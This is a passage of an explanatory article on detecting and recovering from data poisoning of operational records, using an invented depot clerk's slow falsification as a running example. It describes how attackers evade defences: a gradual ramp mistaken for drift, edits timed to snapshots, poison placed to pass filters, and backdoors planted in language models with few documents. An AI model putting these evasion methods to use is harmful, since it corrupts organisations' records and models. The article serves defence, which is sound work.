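Suppose a database administrator at the invented depot waits until the end of the year and then writes the whole slow ramp into the ledger in one afternoon. The ledger now looks exactly like the clerk's, and every control chart gives the same result as before. But the depot took a snapshot of the ledger at the end of each of the first three quarters. The next table again omits random variation in demand.

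| Weeks covered | Issues in the snapshot | Issues in the current ledger | Units added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 1,300 | 1,322.75 | 22.75 |
| 1–26 | 2,600 | 2,687.75 | 87.75 |
| 1–39 | 3,900 | 4,095 | 195 |

Two copies of the same record should be identical, so comparing them reveals even a one-unit change that normal weekly variation in demand could mask. The remaining 149.5 false units fall in weeks 40 to 52, which no snapshot covers yet. More frequent snapshots would give the administrator less time to alter a record before it is copied.

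Honest corrections also make the copies differ. The depot can compare the differences with its log of corrections and investigate any that have no matching entry. It can also check whether the logged corrections mostly raise or mostly lower the figure. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance that at least 31 of 40 corrections would raise the figure is about one in 3,000. Honest corrections can also go mostly in one direction, for instance because clerks forget to book parts more often than they book them twice, so the depot should compare the result with earlier years.

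Predictable snapshots create another weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can time an edit so that it is copied before anyone corrects it. The NSA's guidance cites an analysis in which this method could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The guidance recommends randomising the order of snapshots or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

The depot's administrator could also do the opposite, restoring the true figures before each snapshot and putting the false ones back before the model trains. To prevent this, the depot should train the model on the snapshot. NSA's guidance recommends a related check, in which the organisation verifies the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the training and audit the whole database.

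### Unchanged does not mean true

All these checks would miss the clerk's slow ramp, because he enters each false figure before any hash or snapshot of it exists. The hash chain then preserves his false units along with the genuine ones. Content credentials, which are signed information about who made a file and how, have the same limitation. NSA's guidance quotes a warning that such information alone cannot establish whether the content is true.

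Preserved copies still make the clerk's task harder. He can no longer fabricate a year of records in an afternoon, so he needs access for the whole year, and each week adds to the risk that the workshops' totals or a random audit will expose him. Snapshots from before he started also give the depot a baseline for comparison and a copy it may be able to restore.

### What official guidance asks for

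NSA's May 2025 guidance covers preserved copies in much more detail than the truth of new records. It recommends using signatures and append-only logs, checking hashes when downloading data, and discarding anything that does not match. It also lists cross-verification, fact-checking and source analysis as ways to keep out false information, but gives no procedure for doing them in a warehouse or plant.

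It also suggests adding honest data to outnumber the poisoned examples, with the caveat that this works only when there are few of them. This would not help the invented depot, which has no honest weeks to add because the clerk alters every week's total.

CISA's December 2025 principles apply more directly to operational records. CISA tells owners of critical infrastructure to find out where their training data are stored, keep that storage under their own control, and manage who can view or change the data, including AI vendors with remote access. It also calls for a data integrity programme that covers AI systems. In a fictional example, a company plans a model that predicts failures of an industrial generator from sensor readings and maintenance records. One requirement is to log any access or changes to the combined data. Such a log would help expose later edits, but not an original entry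 in which a technician recorded a sound part as faulty.

More recently, Hershkovitz recommended in an April 2026 think tank publication that agencies require provenance and integrity controls while people are still creating a dataset, not only when a model goes into use. For operational records, this would mean starting at the scanner or sensor, since a signature added just before training cannot show what happened to a record earlier.

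NSA's guidance says that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be data drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. For gradual poisoning, this rule is the weakest part of the guidance. It may be true of most changes, but a falsifier who knows the rule has an obvious reason to go slowly. The gradual changes would count as drift, and one of the remedies the guidance lists for drift is regular retraining on the latest data, which would include the falsified records.

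## Can poisoned records be found through their effect on the model?

False records change what a model learns, so an analyst can look for them by retraining the model without some records and testing it on data known to be genuine. If its predictions improve, the omitted records may be false. This method doesn't require anyone to record each fact twice, but the organisation needs some data it trusts and has to pay for the extra training.

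### Leaving out one record

In 2008, researchers working on spam filters proposed a test called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). It compares a model trained with a given record to one trained without it, and rejects the record if including it makes predictions on trusted data clearly worse.

Suppose the invented depot forecasts weekly demand as the average of the past 52 weeks. With the slow ramp in the ledger, the forecast is 106.6 units. The depot also has an auditor's counts of the units issued in 13 weeks, which average 100 a week. The depot tests week 52, where the ledger shows 113 units, by leaving it out of the forecast. The forecast falls to 106.5, and its typical error on the audited weeks falls from 12.00 units to 11.93.

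This improvement is too small to justify rejecting a record, and a genuine record of 113 would produce the same improvement, because leaving out any high record improves a forecast that is too high. If mechanics really drew 125 units in week 4 and the clerk added one, RONI would rate that week as much more suspicious than week 52, which contains 13 false units.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tested RONI on regression models, which predict a number. For ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, the average squared error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence. They explain that RONI does not suit data in which each record has a small effect, unlike spam, where a single email can contain a whole dictionary and do visible damage. Their validation set of 50 records could have contained false ones, so RONI might have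 done somewhat better with a fully trusted set.

Trusted data are hard to get. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an organisation with plenty of trusted data could train on those alone, and they leave open whether a small amount is enough. If the depot's audited weeks are also in the ledger, comparing the audited and ledger totals directly works better than retraining, because RONI does not remove the variation in demand.

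RONI is also slow because it trains at least one model per record. Jagielski and colleagues ran it on patient data in about 15 seconds, but if the invented depot's model took ten minutes to train, testing a year's 500,000 slips would take more than nine years.

### Estimating a record's influence

An influence estimate avoids most of this training. It uses the finished model to approximate how the parameters would change without a given record:

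change in parameters ≈ *H*⁻¹ × *g* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of records, and *g* is the rate at which the error on this record changes as each parameter increases. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the average error over all records curves at the fitted parameters.

For a simple average, with half the squared difference between forecast and record as the error, *H* is 1 and *g* is the forecast minus the record. For week 52, *g* is 106.625 − 113 = −6.375, and dividing by 52 gives an estimated change in the forecast of −0.123. Actually leaving the week out would change the depot's forecast by −0.125.

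*H* has a row and a column for every parameter. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) note in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that the time needed to solve equations of this kind grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore takes about 1,000 times as long, so analysts have to use approximations for large neural networks.

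An influence estimate shows how much each record affects a result, but not whether the record is false. In the invented workshop's falsified records, repair A succeeded in 384 of 500 cases and repair B in 386 of 500. Of A's 116 recorded failures, 16 are false. All 116 have the same influence because the model uses only the repair and the outcome.

Removing one of A's failures raises its success rate from 76.8% to 76.95%, still below B's 77.2%. The recommendation does not change because the other false records still support it. An analyst who tests records one at a time would conclude that none of them affects the recommendation.

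Removing any three of A's failures puts A ahead again, whether those records are true or false. The workshop also could not test every set of three records by retraining, because 1,000 records contain about 166 million such sets.

The ranking is still useful for choosing which records to audit. One of A's failures has about three times as much influence on the comparison as one of B's successes, so an auditor would start with A's failures. About 14% of them are false, compared with 3.2% of all the records. The auditor would need to check about 20 of them for a 95% chance of finding a false one, instead of about 90 records chosen from the whole file. (This assumes that the auditor recognises a false record on inspection.)

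### Comparing periods and sources

The effects of small falsifications add up when the analyst leaves out or compares larger groups of records. If the analyst trains a separate model on each quarter of the invented depot's year with the slow ramp, the four forecasts are about 101.8, 105, 108.3 and 111.5 units. The last is 9.75 units above the first, or about 2.5 standard errors. This takes only four rounds of training, but real growth in demand would give the same result.

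Comparing sources helps to rule out real growth in demand. Suppose the depot has four counters that each issue about 100 units a week, and the clerk controls one of them. If a separate model were trained on a year of each counter's records, the forecast would be about 106.6 units for the clerk's counter and 100 for each of the others. This difference is about four standard errors if demand varies independently between counters. A larger fleet would normally raise all four forecasts, although one counter might really have become busier.

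*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) describes a well-known method for cleaning the training data of network attack detectors. The method trains many small models on short stretches of time and compares them to find poisoned data. Koh and colleagues quote its assumption that, in a long enough data set, an attack appears only in "small and relatively confined time intervals". A clerk who falsifies records every week for a year violates that assumption.

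### TRIM and the warfarin experiment

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM, a form of robust regression, for deliberately poisoned data. Suppose an analyst has *N* records and believes *n* of them are genuine.

1. Choose *n* records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all *N* records.
3. Keep the *n* records with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the retained records stops changing.

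Suppose the invented depot has ten weekly records of 98, 114, 86, 102, 100, 95, 105, 100, 150 and 160 units, and believes that two are false. The model is the average of the records used. In an unlucky start, TRIM leaves out 86 and 95, so the first average is 116.1. The largest residuals are 43.9 for the record of 160 and 33.9 for the record of 150. TRIM drops those two records and restores 86 and 95, and the average becomes 100. The next round selects the same eight records, so the process stops.

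The analyst has to tell TRIM how many records are false, and most of the records must be genuine. If the false records number *α* times the genuine ones, the guarantee is

error on a share 1 − *α* of the genuine records ≤ clean model's error / (1 − *α*)

where both errors are average squared errors. (For models that penalise large coefficients, the clean model's error includes the penalty.) When *α* is 20%, the limit is 1.25 times the clean model's error. The formula does not limit the error on the remaining genuine records. It also applies to the best possible choice of *n* records, while TRIM may settle on a worse one.

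The main test was the earlier warfarin experiment, in which the models predicted each patient's weekly dose from demographic data, genes and other medicines. An attacker who knew the model and its training data added false records, chosen to do as much damage as possible, until they made up 20% of the training set. The table shows how much this changed the doses predicted by LASSO, another linear model that penalises large coefficients.

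| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least |
|---|---|
| 90% | 37% |
| 75% | 93% |
| 50% | 139% |
| 25% | 224% |
| 10% | 359% |

The study's text calls the 93% an average, but its table lists quantiles, so three quarters of patients had their doses changed by at least 93%. With 8% false records, half the patients still had their doses changed by about 75%.

TRIM kept the average squared error within 1% of the clean model's on the warfarin, loan and house-price data. It took about 0.02 seconds on the warfarin data. Huber regression, an older robust method that squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, sometimes did worse than no defence. These results are impressive, but the attacker optimised the false records against ordinary regression, not TRIM.

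### What if nobody knows how many records are false?

Müller and colleagues object that an organisation does not know how many records are false, or whether any are. TRIM leaves some false records in if it removes too few, and the model loses genuine information if it removes too many. They therefore developed iTrim, which runs TRIM with several assumed shares of false records and measures the error on the records that remain each time. This error falls steeply while there are still false records to remove and only slightly afterwards, so iTrim chooses the share at which the steep fall ends. On 26 data sets, it did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%.

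They also ran another warfarin test with a weaker attacker, who did not know the model and whose false records made up only 2% of the data set. This share is realistic because each of the 59 contributors supplied about 1.7% of the data set on average. The table gives the average absolute error in the predicted dose.

| Model | Clean data | 2% false records | After iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
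| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |

For the median model, the false records reduced the number of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the correct one) by 21%, and iTrim reversed this. But Huber regression worked almost as well without iTrim. This attack gave false patients ordinary characteristics and extreme doses, which a robust method can easily detect. In the 2018 attack, the attacker also chose the characteristics, and Huber regression failed.

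TRIM is much less effective against the slow ramp. Suppose the invented depot averages three years of records, two clean and the third with the ramp, and correctly sets TRIM to treat a third of the weeks as false. The ordinary average is 102.2 units. TRIM lowers it only to about 101.9, because it discards about 32 genuine weeks and 20 false ones. Most of the false weeks lie well within ordinary variation, while many genuine weeks are unusually busy or quiet. For the same reason, iTrim would find no clear bend in the error.

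### Poison that passes the filters

Many organisations filter their data once, before training. Koh and colleagues tested five such filters on classifiers, which sort items into categories. The filters discarded records that were far from the centre of their category, far from their nearest neighbours, poorly predicted by the model or outside the main patterns in the data. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each category.

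Older attacks failed against these filters, but Koh and colleagues then placed false records where the filters would accept them. With 3% false records, a spam classifier's error rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's error rose from 12% to 29%.

The filters failed partly because they compared each record with data that already included the poison. A false record does not look isolated when several others are close to it, and its residual can be small because training has already shifted the model towards it. Both apply to the clerk's entries in the invented depot, since each falsified week resembles the weeks around it and the forecast has risen with them.

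Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the genuine training data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most insiders would have. When the defender used a different training method from the one the attacker expected, only the filter based on prediction errors prevented much of the damage. Koh and colleagues did not test TRIM, which refits the model as it removes records, so their results do not refute it.

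The attacks were much less effective on two sets of images. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They proved for idealised data that linear classifiers resist poisoning when the categories are far apart, each category varies little, and the attacker can use only a small range of values. By this standard, the invented workshop's two repairs are an easy target because their success rates are so close.

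Other researchers responded with new training methods. *Sever* (2018) proposes one with a mathematical guarantee that holds if extreme values are not too common in the genuine data. In tests, it reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. On the same spam data with 1% outliers, its error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler filters and 3% without outliers. On a regression task predicting protein activity, with 10% of the data corrupted, its average squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 for the best simpler filter and 1.23 on clean data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) also reports that filters fail when poisoned records are close to clean ones, and presents a faster training method that stopped several kinds of attack.

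Koh and colleagues doubt that better filters alone will solve the problem, because an attacker can shift an average using only values that look realistic, as in the slow ramp.

Recent work on tables and time series has not tested these methods on a case like the depot's. For example, the 2025 robust regression for New England's electricity load was tested only against random changes. Any test like RONI, which looks for records that worsen validation performance, also has trouble with the many attacks that leave that performance unchanged.

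Further training on clean data weakened Xiang and colleagues' backdoors in forecasting models. An analyst could therefore also test a model by comparing its forecasts before and after such training, but the difference would appear only when the input contained the trigger, which the analyst does not know.

### Votes among separately trained models

An organisation can limit the effect of false records on predictions instead of trying to find them. It splits its training records into separate groups, trains a model on each group and uses the most common prediction. Each false record can then change at most one model's prediction.

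Suppose the invented workshop splits its 1,000 repair records into 50 groups and trains a model on each, and 31 of the 50 models recommend repair A. If a falsifier alters five records, he can change at most five votes, whatever he writes in them, so A still wins by at least 26 to 24. With six altered records, he might force a tie. The workshop has to assign records to groups by something the falsifier cannot change, such as a serial number, or one altered record could affect two groups.

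Using fewer groups gives each model more data but also gives each vote more weight. With ten groups and a vote of eight to two, the guarantee covers only two altered records. The 32 changes that reversed the workshop's recommendation would affect about 24 of the 50 groups, far more than the guarantee allows. The clerk alters records in the depot's ledger every week, so every group would contain false records.

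Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, note that defences based on the number of false records may fail once those records exceed about 0.1% of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This result does not transfer directly to numerical records, because clean text probably contains few examples that contradict a rare trigger, whereas each false quantity in an average is diluted by all the genuine ones.

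### Votes among models from different periods

Wang and Feizi measure an attack by time instead of by the number of records:

earliness = end of data collection − date of the first false record + 1

duration = date of the last false record − date of the first false record + 1

If the clerk in the invented depot falsifies weeks 14 to 26 and the depot trains its model at the end of week 52, the attack has an earliness of 39 weeks and a duration of 13. The number of false records in those weeks does not affect either figure.

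Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one new model in each period, using only the data from the last few periods. The prediction is the majority vote of the latest *k* models. An attack with an earliness of *τ* periods can affect only the newest *τ* models, so the winning answer is safe if, among the older models,

votes for the winner ≥ votes for any rival + *τ*

Suppose there are 24 monthly models and an attack began eight months ago. If the 16 older models split 13 to 3, the winner still leads by 13 to 11 even if all eight newer models vote for the rival. If ties go to the rival, the winner needs at least one more vote than the rival.

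If the limit is on how long an attack lasts, the winner must still win no matter when in the history the attack occurs. One poisoned month also affects several models if each model uses several months of data. With 12 months per model, it can affect 12 of the 24 models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method by predicting which of 41 categories each of 191,939 headlines belonged to. The headlines came from the news site HuffPost and dated from 2012 to 2017. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. With 24 models, each trained on one month, they could guarantee correct predictions for what they call a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these guarantees on data they assumed was clean and did not run any attacks.

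This approach requires little extra computing. The organisation trains only one new model per period, which it might do anyway, and keeps the old ones. Each prediction requires running all *k* models, but they can share most of their calculations.

Keeping the old models also means that an administrator at the invented depot who rewrites last year's records cannot change the votes of models trained before the edit. But the guarantee depends on attackers being unable to set the dates of records directly. A clerk may be able to backdate slips, so the depot should date each slip by when an append-only log received it.

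The guarantee fails if an attack lasts long enough. With 24 monthly models, an attack that began more than 12 months ago may have affected more than half of them, so the guarantee no longer covers any prediction, even if all the older models agree. After two years, the clerk may have influenced every model.

The slow ramp causes trouble even earlier. To forecast quantities, the depot can use the median of the models' forecasts instead of a vote. If each of the 24 models forecasts the average of its own month, and the ramp covers the second year, the mean forecast is 103.3 units and the median is only slightly lower, at about 102.9. Monthly averages vary by about 4.8 units by chance, so the falsified months mix with the genuine ones and pull the median up.

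If the depot kept more models, say 60, the guarantee could cover attacks that began up to 30 months ago, but the oldest models would be five years out of date. Older data can make a model much less accurate. On world news headlines in the HuffPost data, a model trained on the latest month classified 59% correctly, but one trained on the latest 12 months classified only 26% correctly.

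## How can an attack be told from a real change, and what follows an alarm?

When falsification is rare, most alarms are false, even if the test is good. Suppose an organisation monitors 10,000 series of records, five of which have been falsified. A test that catches 80% of falsified series will find four. If it also wrongly flags 1% of genuine series, it will raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 4% of all its alarms will be real.

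People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm without considering how rare the event is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) described a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches 70% of the intrusion records and wrongly flags one genuine record in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, at most about 2% are real, even if it catches every intrusion record. These rates are assumptions, but Axelsson plausibly concludes that staff who see mostly false alarms soon learn to ignore all of them.

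### Adding a second test

The organisation could make its test stricter. If the test scores follow a normal distribution, a limit that flags one genuine series in 10,000 would raise about one false alarm, but would find on average only about 1.5 of the five falsified series.

A second, independent test works better. With the same error rates, it confirms about 3.2 of the four real alarms and only one of the 100 false ones. But requiring both tests to raise an alarm reduces the share of falsified series caught from 80% to 64%.

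| Rule for raising an alarm | Falsified series found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.0 | 100 | 4% |
| One test with a stricter limit | 1.5 | 1 | 59% |
| Two independent tests agree | 3.2 | 1 | 76% |
| Two tests agree but share half their false alarms | 3.2 | 50.5 | 6% |

The last row shows what happens when two tests give false alarms for the same reason. For example, two control charts on the same ledger will both go off if the fleet grows. If half of the first test's false alarms have a cause like this, the second test will repeat all 50 of them, so adding it helps very little. Pairing a chart on the ledger with a comparison between the ledger and the workshops' own totals works better, because real growth does not affect the difference between the two records.

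*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. For a stock ledger, waiting helps to rule out chance, since a few busy weeks soon pass, but it does not separate falsification from real growth, because both persist.

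### Evidence for falsification

An investigator can combine several pieces of evidence using odds. With one test, the odds that an alarm is real are 4 to 100, or 1 to 25. Each finding multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often it occurs when records are falsified to how often it occurs when they are not.

Suppose the alarm at the invented depot concerns one part, and the workshops' totals have not risen with the ledger. If this happens in 90% of falsified cases and 5% of the others, it multiplies the odds by 18, which raises the probability of falsification from 4% to 42%. If the increase also appears only on one clerk's slips, and this happens in 80% of falsified cases and 10% of the others, the probability rises to 85%. (These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that neither finding makes the other more likely within each group.)

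A change that follows one site, user or device is suspicious because real growth usually affects everyone who serves the same vehicles. But a badly calibrated scanner or a clerk who misunderstands a form can produce the same pattern. The depot can learn more by swapping two clerks between counters. If the 13 extra units a week move with the clerk, the counter's customers are not the cause, but the swap can't show whether the clerk is dishonest or has a bad habit. With a weekly standard deviation of 10 units, the average over four weeks has a standard error of 5, so a shift of 13 would be fairly clear.

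A known cause should explain the size and date of a change as well as its direction. If the fleet grew by 5% in March, the depot would expect to use about 105 units a week from then on, along with more gaskets and workshop hours. If the records show 113, 8 units are still unexplained. An attacker can also take advantage of a real change, so finding a genuine cause should not end the investigation.

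The weakest of these clues is who benefits from the change. A supplier earns more from larger orders whether the demand is real or false. If someone may benefit, investigators have good reason to prioritize that alarm and keep that person away from the evidence, but the benefit doesn't prove an attack.

### Drift detectors on poisoned data

Some organisations use drift detectors, programs that watch incoming data for concept drift and trigger retraining when they find it. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tested whether such detectors could cope with false data. They used six artificial and six real data streams, each with between one million and 9.6 million records. In one attack, they mislabelled 5% to 25% of the records at random. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial records,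 with each block forming a consistent false pattern.

They compared five standard detectors with their own, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent records and checks its errors for a trend. During training, it limits the influence of extreme records and switches off inputs that look corrupted. Each detector controlled retraining for the same kind of classifier.

With the standard detectors, accuracy often fell close to random guessing as the share of wrong labels grew. The blocks did even more damage, although 100 blocks contain only 25,000 records, half the number in 5% of one of the smallest streams. The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks, and it still ranked first when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels.

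The size of its advantage is hard to interpret. On the study's robustness score, it averaged 0.82 with wrong labels and 0.75 with false blocks, while the best-ranked standard detector averaged 0.66 and 0.46. Higher scores count as better in the study, but the score's formula gives the share of accuracy lost, for which lower is better. The accuracy results support the ranking, so the formula may be wrong.

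Accuracy also measures whether the classifier kept working through the attack, which is different from identifying the attack. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more and more common in a stream, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of the records. The slow ramp in the invented depot breaks this assumption because it affects every week and keeps growing. A detector built on the assumption would probably treat the ramp as real drift and adapt to it.

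More recent work gives little reason to treat a drift alarm as evidence of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared drift alarms with the positions of poisoned samples in data from networks of connected devices. When labels were flipped, no alarm coincided with a poisoned sample. In one test where noise was added, one of 24 alarms did. Exact coincidence is a strict standard, because a detector that accumulates errors often responds some time after the records that caused them. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers affect drift detectors differently, so tests on one do not show how the other will behave.

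### Adapting quickly or quarantining new data

After an alarm, the organisation has to decide whether to keep training on the new records. It can quarantine them, which means storing them separately until someone has checked them.

Suppose weekly issues in the invented depot appear to jump from 100 to 113, and an investigation takes eight weeks. If the increase is real and the forecast stays at 100, the depot runs 104 units short. If the increase is false and the forecast follows it, the depot buys 104 units too many. Quarantine has the lower expected cost when

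probability of falsification × cost of a surplus unit > probability of real growth × cost of a missing unit

After one test, with odds of 1 to 25, this is true only if a surplus unit costs more than 25 times as much as a missing one. That is unlikely, because a missing part can keep a vehicle off the road. After two independent tests agree, the odds are 3.2 to 1, and quarantine is better unless a missing unit costs more than 3.2 times as much as a surplus one. (The calculation treats every false alarm as real growth. Many come from chance, and quarantining those costs less.)

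Adapting quickly is most justified when conditions really do change fast. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of the early months of COVID-19, when models needed daily updates. But once false records are accepted, they enter the baselines used to judge later records, so the mistake of accepting them gets harder to detect over time.

The depot can avoid part of this choice by separating its orders from its training data. It can order 113 units a week for eight weeks while keeping the disputed records out of the model. At worst, it ends up with 104 surplus units, which it can use later, and the model stays clean.

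Such a check could be added to the process many drift detectors already use. When a detector gives an early warning, the system stores recent records in a buffer and trains a replacement model in the background. If the detector then confirms the drift, the replacement takes over automatically. The organisation could instead require someone to compare the buffered records with an independent source before the switch.

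How long quarantine should last depends on how soon that source becomes available. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which discusses fraud detection and similar risk decisions, points out that when labels arrive late, poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects it. Monitoring alone can't prevent this. If the depot counts its stock every 13 weeks, it could hold all new records until the next count. With real growth of 0.25 units a week, a 13-week hold would lower the forecast by at most 3.25 units, which seems a small drawback.

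### Estimating when the change began

A quarantine that starts at the alarm misses the false records entered before it. In week 1 of the slow ramp, the clerk adds 0.25 units, and a test sensitive enough to detect that would raise a false alarm almost every other week on a clean ledger. A test with few false alarms needs more evidence, so it signals later. By the time the CUSUM on the depot's ledger signals in week 35, the clerk has booked 157.5 false units.

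An investigator can estimate when the falsification began by fitting a straight line to the excess over the frozen baseline and extending it back to zero. With 35 weeks of ledger data, this estimate has a standard error of about 14 weeks, so it reveals very little about when the clerk started. Using the difference between the ledger and the workshops' totals, which has a standard deviation of 2 units, reduces the standard error to about three weeks. Both figures assume that the falsification grows linearly.

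Other evidence can narrow the range of possible start dates. A stock count that matched the ledger suggests that the large discrepancies came later, provided that nobody altered the count. The clerk cannot have started before he had access, unless he used a colleague's account. The depot should choose a date well before its best estimate, because choosing one that is too late would lead to another poisoned model. A margin of two standard errors would move the date back about six weeks if the depot uses the workshops' totals, and more than half a year if it uses the ledger alone.

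### Preserving evidence and restoring the records

Before anyone corrects the ledger, the depot should copy it together with the access logs, the paper slips, the model, and the settings of the test that raised the alarm. It should also suspend automatic deletion and scheduled retraining. Someone without write access to the ledger should keep the copies. Any corrections should be added as new entries rather than made by editing existing ones.

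The next step is to trace what else the falsifier could have changed. The investigator lists every record from the same account or device after the estimated start of the falsification, including records for other parts. Each of these records may also have gone into weekly totals, cleaned tables, training labels and other models. Correcting the original record does not correct tables already exported from it.

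The latest trusted snapshot is often the wrong one to restore. In the invented depot, the copy from week 26 already contains 87.75 of the clerk's false units. The depot has to restore a snapshot from before week 1 and rebuild the later weeks from the workshops' totals. If no independent totals exist, it can leave those weeks out, but it may then miss a real change in demand.

### Retraining when some false records remain

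Retraining removes the influence of the records an organisation leaves out, but false records it failed to find still affect the model. For a simple average, the remaining error is proportional to the number of false units left in the data. In the invented depot's falsified year, removing 80% of the false units lowers the average from 106.6 units to about 101.3.

A backdoor can survive the removal of most of the poisoned records, because a model can relearn a repeated pattern from a few examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated. The harmful effects remained even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated records and retrained without them.

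### Can machine unlearning replace retraining?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. For the depot's average, this takes one subtraction and the result is exact. For a large neural network, full retraining can take a great deal of computation, so researchers have developed approximations that need less.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model. They gave each method the full list of poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after an attack meant to lower its overall performance.

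| Treatment | 1.5% poisoned | 2% poisoned | 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the other records | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to differ from the old model on the poisoned records | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poisoned records | 10% | 10% | 10% |
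| Full retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training came close to full retraining here, but it typically failed when the attack targeted particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted attacks on the image classifier, but in this test it left the classifier no more accurate than a random choice among ten categories. No method matched full retraining across all the attacks.

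Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned samples move a model's parameters further than ordinary samples do, so undoing the change takes more computing than the methods had. The parameters also move in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data does not bring them back. Experiments with simpler linear models supported both explanations.

The result fits earlier work. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) found that unlearning could reduce the effect of flipped labels, but none of the methods tested removed it completely. *MUBox* (2025) showed that accuracy can be a misleading sign of recovery. After a label-flipping attack on images, four methods improved accuracy on test data, but the attack still often succeeded.

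Other research addresses cases where the organisation knows only some of the false records. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a method for removing backdoors. The method lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the one it built on. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to work on more kinds of corruption. It adds spare neurons to the model, steers the influence of the corrupted records into them during further training, and then deletes those neurons.

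The tests used an image classifier with 1,000 corrupted training images, which had random wrong labels, labels swapped between two categories or a backdoor trigger. The methods started with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images already identified. The results are averages over all the cases.

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Clean test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
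| No correction | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion did badly on average because it relies on the corruption sitting in a small part of the network, which is plausible for a backdoor but not for random mistakes. Retraining did badly because any corrupted images that were still unknown stayed in the training data and brought the corruption back. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared methods that had the full list of corrupted images, so the two results do not conflict.

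In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) go further and assume that the original training data are gone. Their method needs only a small set of examples with the same type of corruption. They report that it nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. An organisation would still have to know which type of corruption to imitate.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses retraining on clean data as the standard for judging other methods. It also warns that gradient ascent can redirect a backdoor to another category instead of removing it.

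These experiments concern classifiers and language models, and none tests a forecast biased by a slow ramp. A depot has little reason to risk unlearning, since its forecasting model retrains in seconds. A plant with a large neural network could try unlearning temporarily, but it should test the result against trusted records and retrain fully when it can.

### Rechecking past decisions

Correcting the model does not undo the decisions people made with the old one. By week 35, the invented depot's exponential smoothing forecasts have exceeded true demand by about 119 units in total. If the depot ordered what the model forecast, it has those extra parts in stock and can reduce later orders until they are used. If the depot left the false records in place, the forecasts would exceed true demand by another 39 units after the clerk stopped falsifying records.

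Some decisions are more urgent. If a falsified history made the workshop choose the worse repair, it should find and inspect the affected vehicles, starting with those in which a failure would be dangerous. An operator whose anomaly detector was poisoned should run the corrected detector over the old sensor readings, because the poisoning may have hidden another attack.
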